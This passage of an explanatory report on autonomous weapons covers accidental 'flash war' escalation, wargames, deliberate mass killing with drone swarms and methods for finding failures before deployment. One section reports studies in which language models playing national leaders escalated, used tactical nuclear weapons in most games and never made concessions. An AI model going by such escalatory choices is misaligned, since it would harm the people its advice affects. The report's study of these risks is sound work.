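Red has set its coastal battery to return fire automatically at the source of any missile. Within two minutes, the battery destroys the Blue boat that fired and another one nearby. Blue has programmed its other boats to treat an attack on one as an attack on all, so they fire at the battery. By the time Blue's defence minister wakes up, Red has lost forty people and Blue has lost six boats. Red's generals want to bomb Blue's naval base before the rest of its fleet can leave port.

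| Step | What it needs | What could interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| A Blue boat fires | Permission to attack a class of ship in peacetime, and a Red manoeuvre that the navy did not foresee | Arming the boats only on an order from the capital |
| Red's battery replies | An automatic mode that attacks launchers | Automatic fire at incoming missiles only |
| More Blue boats join in | A rule for collective defence, and no recall that gets through | Boats that withdraw after one exchange unless a person orders otherwise |
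| Red concludes that Blue has attacked | No trustworthy evidence of what Blue ordered | A hotline, and a Blue withdrawal that Red can see |
| Red bombs the naval base | A belief that waiting would be costlier | Red forces that could survive a Blue attack |

If any of these steps does not happen, the night ends in a serious incident but not a war. If each step had a one-in-ten chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would have a chance of one in 100,000. But a crisis makes every step more likely at once, because navies send out more patrols, commanders switch systems to automatic and leaders expect the worst. If each chance rose to one in two, the whole sequence would have a chance of one in 32.

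### Accident or attack?

Red's government has to work out why the Blue boat fired. In a quiet year, it might put the chance of Blue starting a war on any given night at one in a million, and the chance of a patrol boat firing by accident at one in 10,000. The shot would then be 100 times as likely to be an accident as an attack. After a month of ultimatums, Red might put the chance of an attack at one in 100 and the chance of an accident, with more boats at sea, at one in 1,000. An attack would then be the more likely explanation by a factor of ten.

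Blue can telephone and apologise, but a country that had attacked on purpose and wanted to delay Red's response might do the same. Recalling the boats would be better evidence of an accident, since an attacker would be reluctant to do it. Blue could also offer the boat's records, though Red would need days to examine them and might suspect forgery. Blue may not even know what happened, if the boat has sunk and jamming had cut its link.

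Governments can also look at the size of an attack, because a country starting a war would probably fire more than one missile. A fault that many weapons share can make this clue misleading. If thirty Blue boats ran the same rule and Red's navy switched on its radars during an exercise, all thirty might fire within a minute, which would look to Red like a coordinated attack. Scharre lists unintended escalation among the possible results of a failure.

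### The stock-market crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010 American share prices plunged within minutes, at one point leaving the Dow Jones index about 9% below the previous day's close, and then recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. A joint report by the two federal market regulators traced the plunge to a fund that was selling stock-index futures worth about $4.1 billion. The fund's program sold in proportion to how much everyone had traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. Fast trading programs bought some of these contracts and resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the fund's program sell faster. The exchange in Chicago disputed how much the fund was to blame. An automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading in the futures for five seconds, after which prices steadied and began to rise.

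Writers on military AI call the equivalent danger a "flash war". CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* summarises the fear that the speed of autonomous weapons could cause unintended escalation. As in the strait, every program can follow its owner's instructions while their combined actions produce a result that no owner wanted.

A little arithmetic shows when this happens. If each shot provokes k shots in reply on average, one shot leads after n rounds of replies to a total of

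1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ

Suppose each shot provokes an average of k shots in reply. If k is below 1, the firing dies out, with a total of about five shots if k is 0.8. If k is above 1, the firing grows until someone intervenes or the ammunition runs out. If k were 1.2 and each reply took ten seconds, one shot would lead to about 1,400 within five minutes. If each reply took a minute, because a missile has to fly to its target, there would be only about ten in that time.

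Weapons are slower than trading programs because ships take hours to reach a new position and launchers need reloading. Leaders might therefore have time to stop the fighting after ten shots, although ten missiles can still kill hundreds of people.

In other respects the navies are worse off than the traders. The Chicago exchange could stop all its traders at once without asking them, and stock exchanges later cancelled the most absurd trades, including shares sold for a cent. No authority can stop both Blue and Red, and a sinking can't be undone. Traders also want the market to reopen, whereas an admiral who is winning may not want a pause. Agreements help somewhat, but the one the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 on incidents at sea gave nobody the power to halt an exchange of fire.

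One side can still stop an exchange of fire by restraining only its own weapons. If each Blue shot provokes b Red shots and each Red shot provokes r Blue shots, a full round of reply and counter-reply multiplies the firing by b × r. With both at 1.2, the product is 1.44 and the firing grows. If Blue restrains its boats so that r falls to 0.5, the product is 0.6 and the firing dies out, even though Red has changed nothing. This is consistent with a tabletop game run by two American institutes, CNAS and the Hoover Institution, in which, Breaking Defense reports, participants thought the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for uncrewed craft even if China refused or cheated. The drawback is that Blue would lose boats that might otherwise have fired back.

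### How human players escalated

RAND, an American research organisation, tested some of these dynamics with a wargame for its exploratory report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). In the scenario, China dominated its region while the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to counterbalance it. All four had autonomous systems. Players could change how autonomous their systems were, and did so to signal resolve. The speed of the systems led to escalation the players had not intended.

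RAND also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals meant to calm a crisis. The captain in the strait relied on such a signal. Another captain might have understood the radar as a warning, but the uncrewed boat could only check it against a rule. According to a Sasakawa Peace Foundation article, people will now have to deter machines, and machines will have to deter each other.

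The RAND game is useful mainly for showing one way events could unfold. It covered a single scenario and used no real autonomous weapons, so the people running it had to decide how the machines would behave. If they assumed that machines respond quickly and forcefully, the players would then find them hard to manage. The game cannot be used to estimate the probability of war, and RAND recommended games with other scenarios.

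*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger game with an accident almost identical to the one in the strait. In 48 teams, 214 national-security experts advised the American president on how to use a new AI-enabled weapon when a US carrier group near Taiwan faced many small vessels of China's maritime militia. In the second half, the president used the weapon regardless of their advice, and a misfire caused Chinese casualties. The teams then planned what to do next.

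Teams that had been aggressive before the accident were aggressive afterwards in 94% of cases. Among teams that had first tried to calm the situation, the figure was 65% (uncertainty range 50% to 78%). How China behaved after the accident affected the teams' choices. Describing the weapon as accurate or its crew as well trained had no detectable effect, though with only 48 teams a modest effect could easily have gone undetected.

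If experts behave this way in reality, an accident would not by itself make many governments more cautious. But every team played the Americans, who knew that the weapon had misfired. The other side would face a harder decision, because it would have suffered the casualties and would have only the Americans' word that the cause was a misfire.

### Losing machines instead of people

Uncrewed weapons might also make a crisis easier to stop. Yuna Wong, who worked on the RAND game, said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that her team had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring. In the game, the first human deaths "really raised the temperature". After Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike at the last minute, saying the expected deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of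 an unmanned aircraft. He might have found it much harder to hold back if a crew had died.

This protects only the side that loses machines, and in the strait Red lost people. Governments may also take more risks with uncrewed craft, and enemies may be more willing to shoot at them. If losing a drone is a fifth as likely to start a war as losing a crewed aircraft, but drones are lost ten times as often, the overall risk doubles. RAND found that crewed systems may deter better, which suggests another drawback of uncrewed ones, since an enemy may be more willing to attack if it expects the other side to tolerate the losses.

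The case for automated defence is stronger. Suppose Red has twenty missile boats and believes a surprise attack could destroy sixteen. Its admirals will want to strike first. If automatic guns and interceptors could stop nine in ten of the incoming missiles, Red might expect to lose about two boats, and its government could wait to find out what happened before deciding how to respond. A defence that fires only at missiles also kills nobody when it works, so it gives the other side little reason to retaliate.

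An automated missile defense system can still hit the wrong target, as Patriot did in 2003. An effective system may also tempt its owner to attack first, because it would only have to intercept the weapons that survived the attack. On balance, though, automating missile interception probably makes a crisis safer when few friendly or civilian aircraft are nearby. The same argument doesn't support letting an autonomous patrol boat choose which ships to attack.

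### Language models as leaders

Since 2024 researchers have also simulated crises with language models in place of leaders. Armed forces are considering these models as advisers, though the models don't control patrol boats. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of one model play eight invented countries for fourteen simulated days. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions, ranging from diplomatic visits to nuclear attack. They repeated this with five models and three opening situations, one of which contained no conflict.

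All five models escalated in some form, and most did so even when the simulation began peacefully. Arms races were common, and nuclear attacks were rare. One of the five had no safety training, and Rivera and colleagues reported it separately because it did not represent models in ordinary use. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), no model de-escalated over the course of a simulation. Rivera and colleagues cautioned that their prompts had probably influenced the models' behaviour. All five models are now long out of date.

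Newer models escalated much further in a harsher game. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from it. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. No model made a concession, although eight of the thirty possible actions were concessions or surrender. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

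Payne also built accidents into the game. A nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of becoming more violent than the model had chosen, and only the side responsible knew that the escalation was accidental. At a 10% chance, twenty such actions would produce at least one accident 88% of the time. Accidents occurred in 86% of games, and they turned lesser nuclear actions into two of the tournament's three all-out nuclear attacks. In one game, Claude reasoned that its opponent did not know an earlier escalation had been accidental and might see a deliberate one as part of the same plan.

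The rules of the game encouraged much of this. On each turn, the side that chose the more violent action generally gained territory in proportion to how much more violent it was, and a large enough lead won the game. One leader's briefing also described him as unpredictable and tolerant of risk. GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in games without a deadline, but used them in every game that had one. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial and says that 21 games are too few to establish all the findings firmly.

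*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers from eight models and got very different results. On crisis questions, every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time, though nuclear threats made up 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

Part of the gap arises because one study counts games and the other counts single answers. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions across both sides. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of games would include it. The remaining difference, between 47% and 95%, probably reflects how the researchers set up the problem, as well as the choice of models. A model answering a single question doesn't face an advancing opponent or a deadline by which it could lose.

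Smaller changes to a prompt can also alter a model's advice. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same crisis question five times, changing only the order of the options, all five answers agreed 43% of the time. For 24% of these questions, a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. Models chose nuclear threats or use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, a difference that may partly reflect the two countries' real policies. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute over Greenland. All eight models escalated more when the prompt stressed coercion, and prompts that stressed norms strongly reduced escalation.

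These experiments are therefore weak evidence of how often real leaders would escalate. The models lose nothing in a nuclear war, and they cannot yet stand in for particular people. When Lamparth and colleagues told older models that every adviser was a strict pacifist, or an aggressive sociopath, the models' choices did not change significantly. The experiments also do not measure how an officer would use a model's advice, or how a patrol boat with fixed rules would behave. They do show that advice from a single run of a model may depend on wording that no commander would consider important, so an armed force cannot rely on testing the model in only one kind of scenario.

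### Nuclear weapons

On 26 September 1983 Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet command centre near Moscow when the satellite warning system signalled the launch of one American missile, and then of four more. The computer gave the alert its highest reliability rating. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He thought a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight reflected by high clouds had triggered the alert.

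Petrov used knowledge that the warning system lacked, and a program that forwarded every highly rated alert would have forwarded this false alarm. Accounts that credit him with preventing a nuclear war go beyond the evidence, since he could not launch anything himself and his superiors might also have doubted an attack by five missiles. His reasoning relied on that small number, so it would not have helped if sunlight had produced 500 false launch detections.

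Autonomous weapons without nuclear warheads could also make nuclear war more likely. A weapon designed to attack military radars might destroy one that watches for nuclear missiles. Although radars are a lawful type of target, the country that lost this one might suspect that an enemy was blinding it before a nuclear strike. Underwater drones that could follow missile submarines for weeks would create a similar fear even without firing, because those submarines are meant to survive a first strike. The country that owns the submarines might then launch early or give local commanders more freedom to launch.

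Russia did not use nuclear weapons after Ukraine damaged Russian nuclear-capable bombers with small drones in June 2025. This is weak evidence about what would happen after a surprise attack by machines during a crisis between two nuclear powers. People had planned Ukraine's attack and chosen its targets, the two countries were already at war, and Russia still had its land-based missiles and submarines.

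According to Jensen and colleagues, the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan have promised, in varying terms, to keep people in charge of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Israel and North Korea are the only nuclear-armed states that have not. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, jointly affirmed the need for human control. These are political statements, and an outsider would struggle to verify what a country's launch software can do.

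Countries also have an incentive to automate nuclear retaliation. Payne cites experiments suggesting that a nuclear threat may be more credible when an automated system would carry it out, because an enemy cannot hope that a leader will lose his nerve. But a country that automated its retaliation would have nobody in the position of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who correctly dismissed a missile warning in 1983, and a false alarm could start the war that the threat was meant to prevent.

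A person who controls the launch decision may also have very little control over what follows. Another RAND paper describes Status-6, a Russian nuclear-armed underwater drone designed to cross the ocean at perhaps 100 km/h and evade defences by itself. A human order to launch it would arguably satisfy the commitment. At that speed, a 6,000-kilometre voyage would take sixty hours, and because communication underwater is difficult, the drone's owner might be unable to recall it after a ceasefire.

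The commitments also don't cover what happens before the decision. As RAND notes, an AI system with no connection to the launchers could still advise people on escalation. James Johnson, a researcher on nuclear strategy, argues that such advice will be fundamentally destabilising because it replaces human critical thinking, empathy and intuition. That is too sweeping, since software that compared the satellite alert with the ground radars would have supported Petrov's judgment. But a leader with ten minutes and only a machine's assessment is in much the same position as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, and a promise of human control does not give the leader a second source of information.

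## Deliberate mass killing with autonomous weapons

A recall order, a watchful supervisor and a high confidence threshold only help if the weapon's owner wants to avoid killing the wrong people, so they offer no protection when the owner has ordered the killing of civilians. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call this misuse, where the risk comes from human intent and the system may work exactly as designed.

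### Killing without more operators

A pilot who flies a small drone by radio usually controls one at a time. If a commander wants 10,000 drone attacks in an eight-hour night and each flight takes half an hour, the operation requires 625 pilots, all willing to kill whoever appears on the screen. With autonomous drones, the commander needs 10,000 drones and enough people to launch them, and those people may never see a victim or know what the target is.

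Ukraine's drone raid on Russian bombers in June 2025 still depended on human operators. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that it used 117 drones and as many operators.

Autonomy matters more for killing people than for destroying buildings, because people move. A drone sent to kill them needs either a pilot or software that can find them on arrival. Attackers can already hit fixed targets without pilots. In September 2019, 18 drones and seven cruise missiles hit Saudi oil plants and halved the country's output. According to roboticist Noel Sharkey's Scientific American article *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind*, each drone apparently flew to preprogrammed coordinates.

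A few people could kill thousands long before there were drones. One aircraft dropped the bomb that killed at least 70,000 civilians in Hiroshima. Autonomous weapons could let a similarly small group kill on a large scale while choosing each victim.

### Stuart Russell and *Slaughterbots*

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has warned governments since 2015 that autonomous weapons could be used for mass killing. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he argues that a weapon without a crew can be far smaller and cheaper than a tank or helicopter. Because nobody has to supervise each weapon, a small group could launch as many as it could afford. The attackers could also choose their victims, such as "all the males aged between 12 and 60 in a city". Unlike a nuclear weapon, these weapons would leave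 the city standing, and attacks could grow from ten deaths to 100,000 with no obvious threshold in between.

In 2017 Russell and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from technology, turned the argument into a short film called *Slaughterbots*. In the film, an arms company's chief executive presents a palm-sized drone that recognises faces and kills with a small explosive charge. He says $25 million worth could kill half a city. Unknown attackers use the drones to murder members of Congress and student activists. When Russell showed the film at a UN meeting in Geneva that November, the Russian ambassador told him angrily that such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. Less than nine years later, a Russian drone without an antenna flew at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia.

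### Lists, crowds and assassinations

Software can estimate a person's sex or age from a picture, though often wrongly. It cannot detect religion or political opinion directly, so a government that wanted to kill members of a religious minority would have to identify them by something else, such as clothing, neighbourhood or a list of names with photographs. Many governments already hold photographs of most of their citizens.

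Recognition errors would do little to restrain a government trying to destroy a minority. With a very low confidence threshold, a weapon would miss few targets but wrongly flag many other people. A commander bound by the laws of war could not accept those errors, but such a government might.

Autonomous weapons may change repression most. A ruler who wants to break up a protest by force needs soldiers who will fire on their fellow citizens, and those soldiers might join the crowd instead. Armed drones would let the ruler rely on a much smaller group of loyal technicians.

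Kallenborn (2020), in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, thinks that assassins could use many drones together to overwhelm a target's defences. He adds that the drones' lack of stealth would suit only attackers who don't mind being identified. *Why We Really Should Ban Autonomous Weapons*, which Russell wrote with Max Tegmark and Toby Walsh for IEEE Spectrum, warns instead of small robots that could kill thousands anonymously. A hundred drones would attract attention, but investigators might still struggle to prove who had sent them if the parts came from ordinary shops.

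Human pilots have already used small drones to kill civilians deliberately. In May 2025, a United Nations commission found that Russian drone pilots, who could see their victims on screen, had killed almost 150 civilians in and around the Ukrainian city of Kherson since July 2024. The commission called the killings crimes against humanity.

### Are armed swarms weapons of mass destruction?

Kallenborn counts a group of drones as a swarm only if they exchange information and adjust their behaviour to one another. He argues that an armed swarm that moves and picks its targets by itself should count as a weapon of mass destruction. The term "weapon of mass destruction" has no settled meaning, and one survey found 20 definitions within the US government alone. Kallenborn therefore asks why governments treat nuclear, biological and chemical weapons differently from other weapons.

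He finds that traditional weapons of mass destruction can kill on a huge scale, cannot spare civilians and work in unusual ways, such as through disease or radiation. Armed autonomous swarms could also kill on a mass scale, although he considers them less lethal than the traditional weapons. He also thinks they cannot yet reliably tell soldiers from civilians. Unlike the traditional weapons, they kill by ordinary means, such as explosives.

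Kallenborn wrote for the Modern War Institute that labelling drone swarms weapons of mass destruction would bring them under the treaties that restrict such weapons on the seabed and in outer space. He also wants export controls to cover them. He suggests that an attack on civilians by 10,000 drones might justify military intervention, whereas an attack by two drones on a military base in an existing war probably would not. Such labels can also change public opinion. In a 2012 poll, 17% of Americans favoured military involvement in Syria, but 63% would favour it if the Syrian government used chemical weapons on its people.

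The political theorist Alex Leveringhaus replies in the University of Surrey's *Reith lectures miss the point in debate about AI in the military* that any weapon can be abused, and he doubts that small autonomous weapons are on a par with weapons of mass destruction. Ten thousand rifles could pass any casualty threshold that 10,000 drones could, but the rifles need thousands of people to fire them. Kallenborn's argument from scale therefore depends on Russell's point about operators.

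Kallenborn's argument about sparing civilians fits deliberate killing badly, because better recognition software would bring a swarm closer to losing the label while making it better at finding members of a minority. Communication between the drones is not essential either, since thousands could kill as many people without it. Kallenborn accepts that any autonomous weapon capable of mass casualties might qualify. Governments that want a legal category would do better to base it on how many people a few operators could kill at once.

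### Scharre's objections

In CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), published a month after the film's release, Scharre calls the film good propaganda but a failed argument for a ban. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes the four assumptions he objected to: that governments will mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no defence against them works, that states cannot keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists can mount large coordinated attacks. He said these ranged from questionable to "completely fanciful".

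His doubt about production has held up least well. Russia and Ukraine now use small drones by the million, though people steer most of them. A sceptic in *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* noted that three years after the film nobody seemed to be publicly developing such drones, and inferred that they were not so easy to make or so useful. Russia's V2U and Ukraine's reported "Terminator mode" have weakened that inference, but neither is a palm-sized weapon built to massacre civilians. Choussat (2026) argues that most of the necessary technology exists, citing fist-sized reconnaissance drones and weapons like the V2U that can track people. Those are separate machines, and nobody has publicly shown a cheap drone that is that small, can track people and kills reliably.

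The price is also uncertain. Russell told a House of Lords committee, in UK Parliament's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), that such weapons might cost as little as a landmine, about £6. Ukraine's small piloted attack drones cost closer to $500. At that price, the film's $25 million would buy 50,000 drones. Even if each drone killed one person, they would kill less than half the population of a city with more than 100,000 people.

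Scharre wrote that governments were working on ways to shoot down, jam, hack or ensnare small drones, and that something as simple as chicken wire could defeat those in the film. Nets do work, and both armies in Ukraine have hung them over roads near the front. Jamming a control link doesn't affect a drone that doesn't have one, but interception can be very effective. Ukraine's air force said it stopped 747 of 810 Russian drones, or 92%, on one night in September 2025. At that rate, about 780 of 10,000 drones would get through, and more would probably do so once the defenders ran short of interceptors.

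Those were mostly large drones that had flown a long way towards a country on alert. A peacetime city has few such defences, and small drones launched nearby would leave almost no time to use them. Russian air defences failed to protect the bombers in June 2025 because the Ukrainians had smuggled their drones close to the bases. Weaver, a security researcher who also develops cheap autonomous drones, therefore wants governments to fund research on defences before they need them. People can also go indoors, and small drones have limited battery life. The attack that September night killed at least four people, very few for 810 drones, though many of the drones were decoys or aimed at infrastructure.

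As of late 2026, the evidence supports Russell's claims about mass production and weapons that need no pilot. It also supports Scharre's view that defences matter. Nobody is known to have sent even a thousand autonomous weapons to hunt people in one attack. An attack that kills dozens or hundreds in an unprepared place now looks much more plausible than the destruction of half a city.

### Would soldiers refuse?

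Human Rights Watch's 2013 letter asking Russell to support its campaign said that robots would lack the human compassion that can check the killing of civilians. Scharre, a former soldier, gives an example in Stanford News' *In Drell Lecture, speaker calls for ethics and humanity*. His team once encountered a young girl whom, he says, the rules of war would have let them shoot. They never considered shooting her, but he thinks a robot that only followed those rules would have fired.

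Nobody had ordered Scharre's team to kill her. Soldiers who do receive such orders have behaved very differently from one case to another.

| Event | Who refused | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Józefów, Poland, 1942 | About a dozen of some 500 German policemen, after their commander offered to excuse them | The others shot about 1,500 Jews |
| My Lai, Vietnam, 1968 | Some soldiers, and a helicopter pilot who landed to protect villagers | American troops killed between 347 and 504 civilians, though the pilot's crew got a small group out |
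| Manila, 1986 | Helicopter crews sent to attack a rebel camp, who landed there and joined the rebels | President Ferdinand Marcos fled the next day |
| Beijing, 1989 | General Xu Qinxian, who would not lead his troops against protesters | The army removed him, and other officers led an assault that killed hundreds or more |

More policemen at Józefów dropped out once the shooting began. The historian Christopher Browning estimated that 10% to 20% of those assigned to the firing squads eventually avoided killing, too few to stop the massacre. The organisers of the 1994 genocide in Rwanda found well over 100,000 people who would take part, many armed with machetes.

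Refusal stopped the attack in Manila because the crews controlled weapons that the president could not quickly replace. Xu commanded thousands of soldiers, but the army had other generals who could replace him. One person's refusal may save some people, as the pilot's did at My Lai, but a massacre usually ends only when too few people are willing to continue it.

These famous cases probably understate the value of refusal, because a ruler who expects the army to disobey may never give the order, and such decisions leave little evidence. The risk of disobedience restrains rulers most when the targets are their own citizens, since soldiers may have relatives in the crowd and the ruler needs most of the army to stay loyal. Autonomous weapons would remove this restraint. Its loss would matter more for repression at home than for massacres of foreigners, because governments have often found people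 willing to carry those out.

One argument for autonomous weapons, made by the roboticist Ronald Arkin and summarised by Kallenborn, is that emotions would not cloud a robot's judgment. Soldiers have murdered civilians out of anger or revenge without orders, and a drone would not do that. Autonomous weapons might therefore reduce the crimes that soldiers commit on their own, while making it easier for a government to commit such crimes as policy.

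### Evidence against the people who gave the order

Arkin also suggests that machines working alongside soldiers could report the soldiers' crimes. Kallenborn objects that this applies only to mixed teams, not to weapons that operate alone. An autonomous weapon could still record who launched it, when, and what kind of target they had entered. A target description such as "all men in this district" would be strong evidence of intent, and harder to explain away than a witness's memory of a spoken order.

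Whether a court saw that record would depend on who kept it. At My Lai, an army photographer used his own camera to take the pictures that exposed the killings, while the pictures he handed in from his army cameras did not show them. In Kherson, the UN commission drew partly on drone videos that had appeared on Russian social media channels. But a government that orders a massacre can encrypt or delete its logs, or buy drones that keep none. Recordings are therefore more useful as evidence against a unit whose superiors want to know what it did than against the superiors themselves.

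### What armed groups could get

*Swarming Terror* (Kallenborn, Ackerman and Bleek, 2022) concludes that terrorists could quite easily acquire many drones but would have considerable difficulty using them together. The Islamic State carried out more than 100 drone attacks in a single month during the battle of Mosul. In January 2018, 13 crude drones attacked two Russian bases in Syria. Russia said it had stopped them all, while a rebel group claimed to have destroyed an expensive missile launcher. Kallenborn found no independent confirmation of the rebel group's claim.

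Russell told the Lords that the Islamic State could convert civilian drones but could not have set up a factory to make millions of weapons. He added that autonomy offers little advantage in a small attack, because human pilots are more effective.

| What a large autonomous attack needs | Who has it | What controls could affect |
|---|---|---|
| Small drones, cameras and computers | Anyone, from ordinary shops | Very large orders |
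| Recognition software | Anyone, often free | Almost nothing |
| Explosive munitions in quantity | Mainly states, and groups that buy or steal from them | Theft, smuggling and illegal sales |
| Factories and testing for thousands of reliable weapons | States and large companies | Production, through inspections and tracking of parts |
| Finished autonomous weapons in large numbers | States, if anyone | Exports and the security of stockpiles |

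Export controls on parts work poorly against small quantities. American rules forbid exporting advanced computers to Russia, yet investigators found Nvidia modules in the drones at Zaporizhzhia. The main international missile-technology guidelines are strictest for craft that can carry half a tonne for 300 kilometres, which leaves small drones largely outside them. Russell thinks trying to contain software is futile. He proposes preventing the large-scale diversion of civilian parts into weapons, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention does with industrial chemicals. A seller could report an order for 20,000 cameras, but would have no reason to question an order for 20.

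Terrorists could get autonomous weapons more easily if states mass-produced them first. One participant in the 2026 discussion *Drone WMDs don't need any new technology* expects terrorists to buy standardised drones the way they smuggle guns, while another doubts that such weapons will ever become a common commodity. Russell's view is closer to the first, and he points to roughly 100 million AK-47 rifles outside government hands. Kallenborn notes in *Swarming Drones* that swarms need a strong industrial base to sustain them. A stolen stock would therefore become less useful as its batteries and software aged, though it could still be enough for one attack.

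In *Deliberating Autonomous Weapons*, Trager suggests nonproliferation instead of an outright ban, since the major powers do not agree to give up the technology. Nonproliferation could slow its spread to other governments. But the major powers would keep their stockpiles, and an armed group unable to build thousands of autonomous weapons might still steal them or receive them from a friendly state.

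## How dangerous failures are looked for before deployment

Before an armed force deploys a weapon it has built for itself, engineers can look for faults by starting with an unacceptable outcome and working back to the conditions that could produce it. Export controls and guarded stockpiles do not address these faults.

Suppose a brigade plans to use a loitering weapon against enemy armoured vehicles in a valley ten kilometres from a neutral country. The weapon circles for up to two hours, searching with a camera and a trained model. It may attack only inside a box that its crew marks on a map, and a supervisor can abort an attack by radio. The unacceptable outcome is that the weapon hits a bus in the neutral country. For that to happen, the weapon must stray across the border, its model must label the bus as an armoured vehicle, and the supervisor must fail to abort the attack in time. Engineers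 ask what could cause each of these failures and trace each cause back until they reach something a person can inspect or change, such as the way the crew types in coordinates.

A scenario built this way covers only the outcome it starts from. An analysis that began with misidentified buses could miss a strike on an armoured car belonging to the neutral country's border guards, because the model would have recognised that vehicle correctly. A chart of possible causes that UNIDIR drew from a 2016 expert meeting helps to widen the search, because it includes changes in the situation after launch and the users' creativity as well as broken parts. For example, a crew might attach a second battery so that the weapon can search for four hours, which gives it twice as long to drift off course.

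### Three analyses of one weapon

A fault tree turns this backward reasoning into a diagram. Bell Laboratories developed the method in the early 1960s for the launch controls of the Minuteman nuclear missile. "And" joins conditions that must all hold, and "or" joins alternative causes. In the invented figures below, the weapon strays across the border on 10 missions in 10,000. Enemy jamming of satellite navigation causes 6 of these, a wrong map 3 and a typing error 1. The model mislabels a bus on 1 mission in 50, and the supervisor fails to abort on 1 in 10. If these events are independent, the chance of hitting the bus is

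0.001 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.000002, or 1 in 500,000 missions

But suppose the jammer that blocks satellite navigation also blocks the supervisor's radio. On those 6 missions nobody can abort, and the chance becomes

(0.0006 × 1 + 0.0004 × 0.1) × 0.02 = 0.0000128, or about 1 in 78,000

The shared cause makes the accident more than six times as likely. The tree also shows that the chance would fall to 1 in 1.25 million if the weapon stopped attacking whenever it lost satellite navigation, because this would remove the jamming branch. However, a tree contains only the causes that somebody thought of, and its result, though it looks precise, is no more accurate than the guesses used to calculate it.

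In failure-mode analysis, engineers take one part at a time, list the ways it could fail and work out what each failure would cause.

| Part | Possible failure | Effect near the border |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation receiver | Accepts a false signal | The weapon searches the neutral country while its computer places it inside the box |
| Camera model | Labels a bus as an armoured vehicle | The weapon attacks the bus unless someone aborts |
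| Radio receiver | Loses the signal | The supervisor cannot abort |
| Self-destruct timer | Stops running | The weapon runs out of power and lands in a village with a live warhead |

The timer is not in the fault tree because the tree started from a bus. But a list that covers each part separately can easily miss the jammer that disables two of them.

Older versions of the method also concentrate on hardware. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, apply the method to each point where a person and an AI system exchange information. They ask, for instance, whether a small change in the input changes the output a great deal, and whether people will use the output as the designer intended. Their example is an imaginary air traffic controller whose software recommends a landing order. If the recommendations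 take too long to understand, the controller may ignore them all or accept them without understanding them. Over the valley, a confidence score that keeps crossing the threshold could have the same effect, because the supervisor might stop looking up after forty alerts that each vanish within a second.

An autonomous weapon can hit the wrong target, such as a bus, even when none of its parts fails. System-theoretic process analysis, which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, is meant to find such cases. Engineers first map which people and machines give orders to which others, and what information comes back. For each order, they then ask how giving it or not giving it could lead to harm, and whether it could do so by coming at the wrong time, stopping too soon or lasting too long.

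Suppose headquarters agrees at noon to let buses from the neutral country collect refugees from the valley. It tells the artillery, but not the office that sets the boundaries for the loitering weapon's crew. A weapon launched at eleven is still circling, and it could hit a bus that has entered the valley without leaving its permitted area.

| The abort order | How it could lead to harm |
|---|---|
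| Nobody gives it | The supervisor has not heard about the buses |
| Someone gives it | The weapon dives into the nearest open field, where refugees are waiting |
| It comes too late | The weapon can no longer turn away |
| It stops too soon | The weapon resumes its search and finds the same bus a minute later |

This analysis finds coordination failures that the other two would probably miss. It does not estimate how likely they are, and for a real weapon the list can have hundreds of entries. It also depends on the engineers knowing that the second office exists.

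### Red teams, wargames and incident records

A red team plays the enemy and tries to make the weapon attack something it shouldn't. It might broadcast false navigation signals, or tow a farm trailer with a pipe on top through the test area. If the weapon attacks the trailer, the engineers know that the fault exists, but not how often it would occur in war. If every trick fails, a real enemy might still find one that works, because it could spend two years looking rather than the red team's two weeks.

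A wargame can include people whom an engineering diagram leaves out. Someone playing a neutral government might shoot down every unidentified drone, or reveal that nobody answers the government's hotline at night. Like the escalation games described earlier, a wargame of this kind can show how events might unfold, but not how likely they are to unfold that way.

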